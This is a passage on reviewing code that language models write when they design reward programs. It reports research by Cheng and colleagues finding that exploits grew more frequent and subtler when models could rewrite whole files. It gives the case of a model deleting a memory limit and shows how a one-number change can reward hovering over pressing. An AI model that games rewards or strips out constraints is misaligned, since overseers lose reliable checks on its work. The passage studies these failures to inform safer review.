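Code review works best when the language model makes small edits. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite the whole file. They recommend limiting edits to a marked part of the program at first, and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. The model couldn't have deleted the memory limit if it had been outside the marked part. But small edits also restrict the search, which may matter if the first reward has the wrong structure.

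Readers can't reliably judge a change's importance by its size, since altering one number in the button program can make hovering earn more reward than pressing. A list of changes also omits any fault present from the start, such as the orientation error that remained in Eureka's robot-hand reward after revision.
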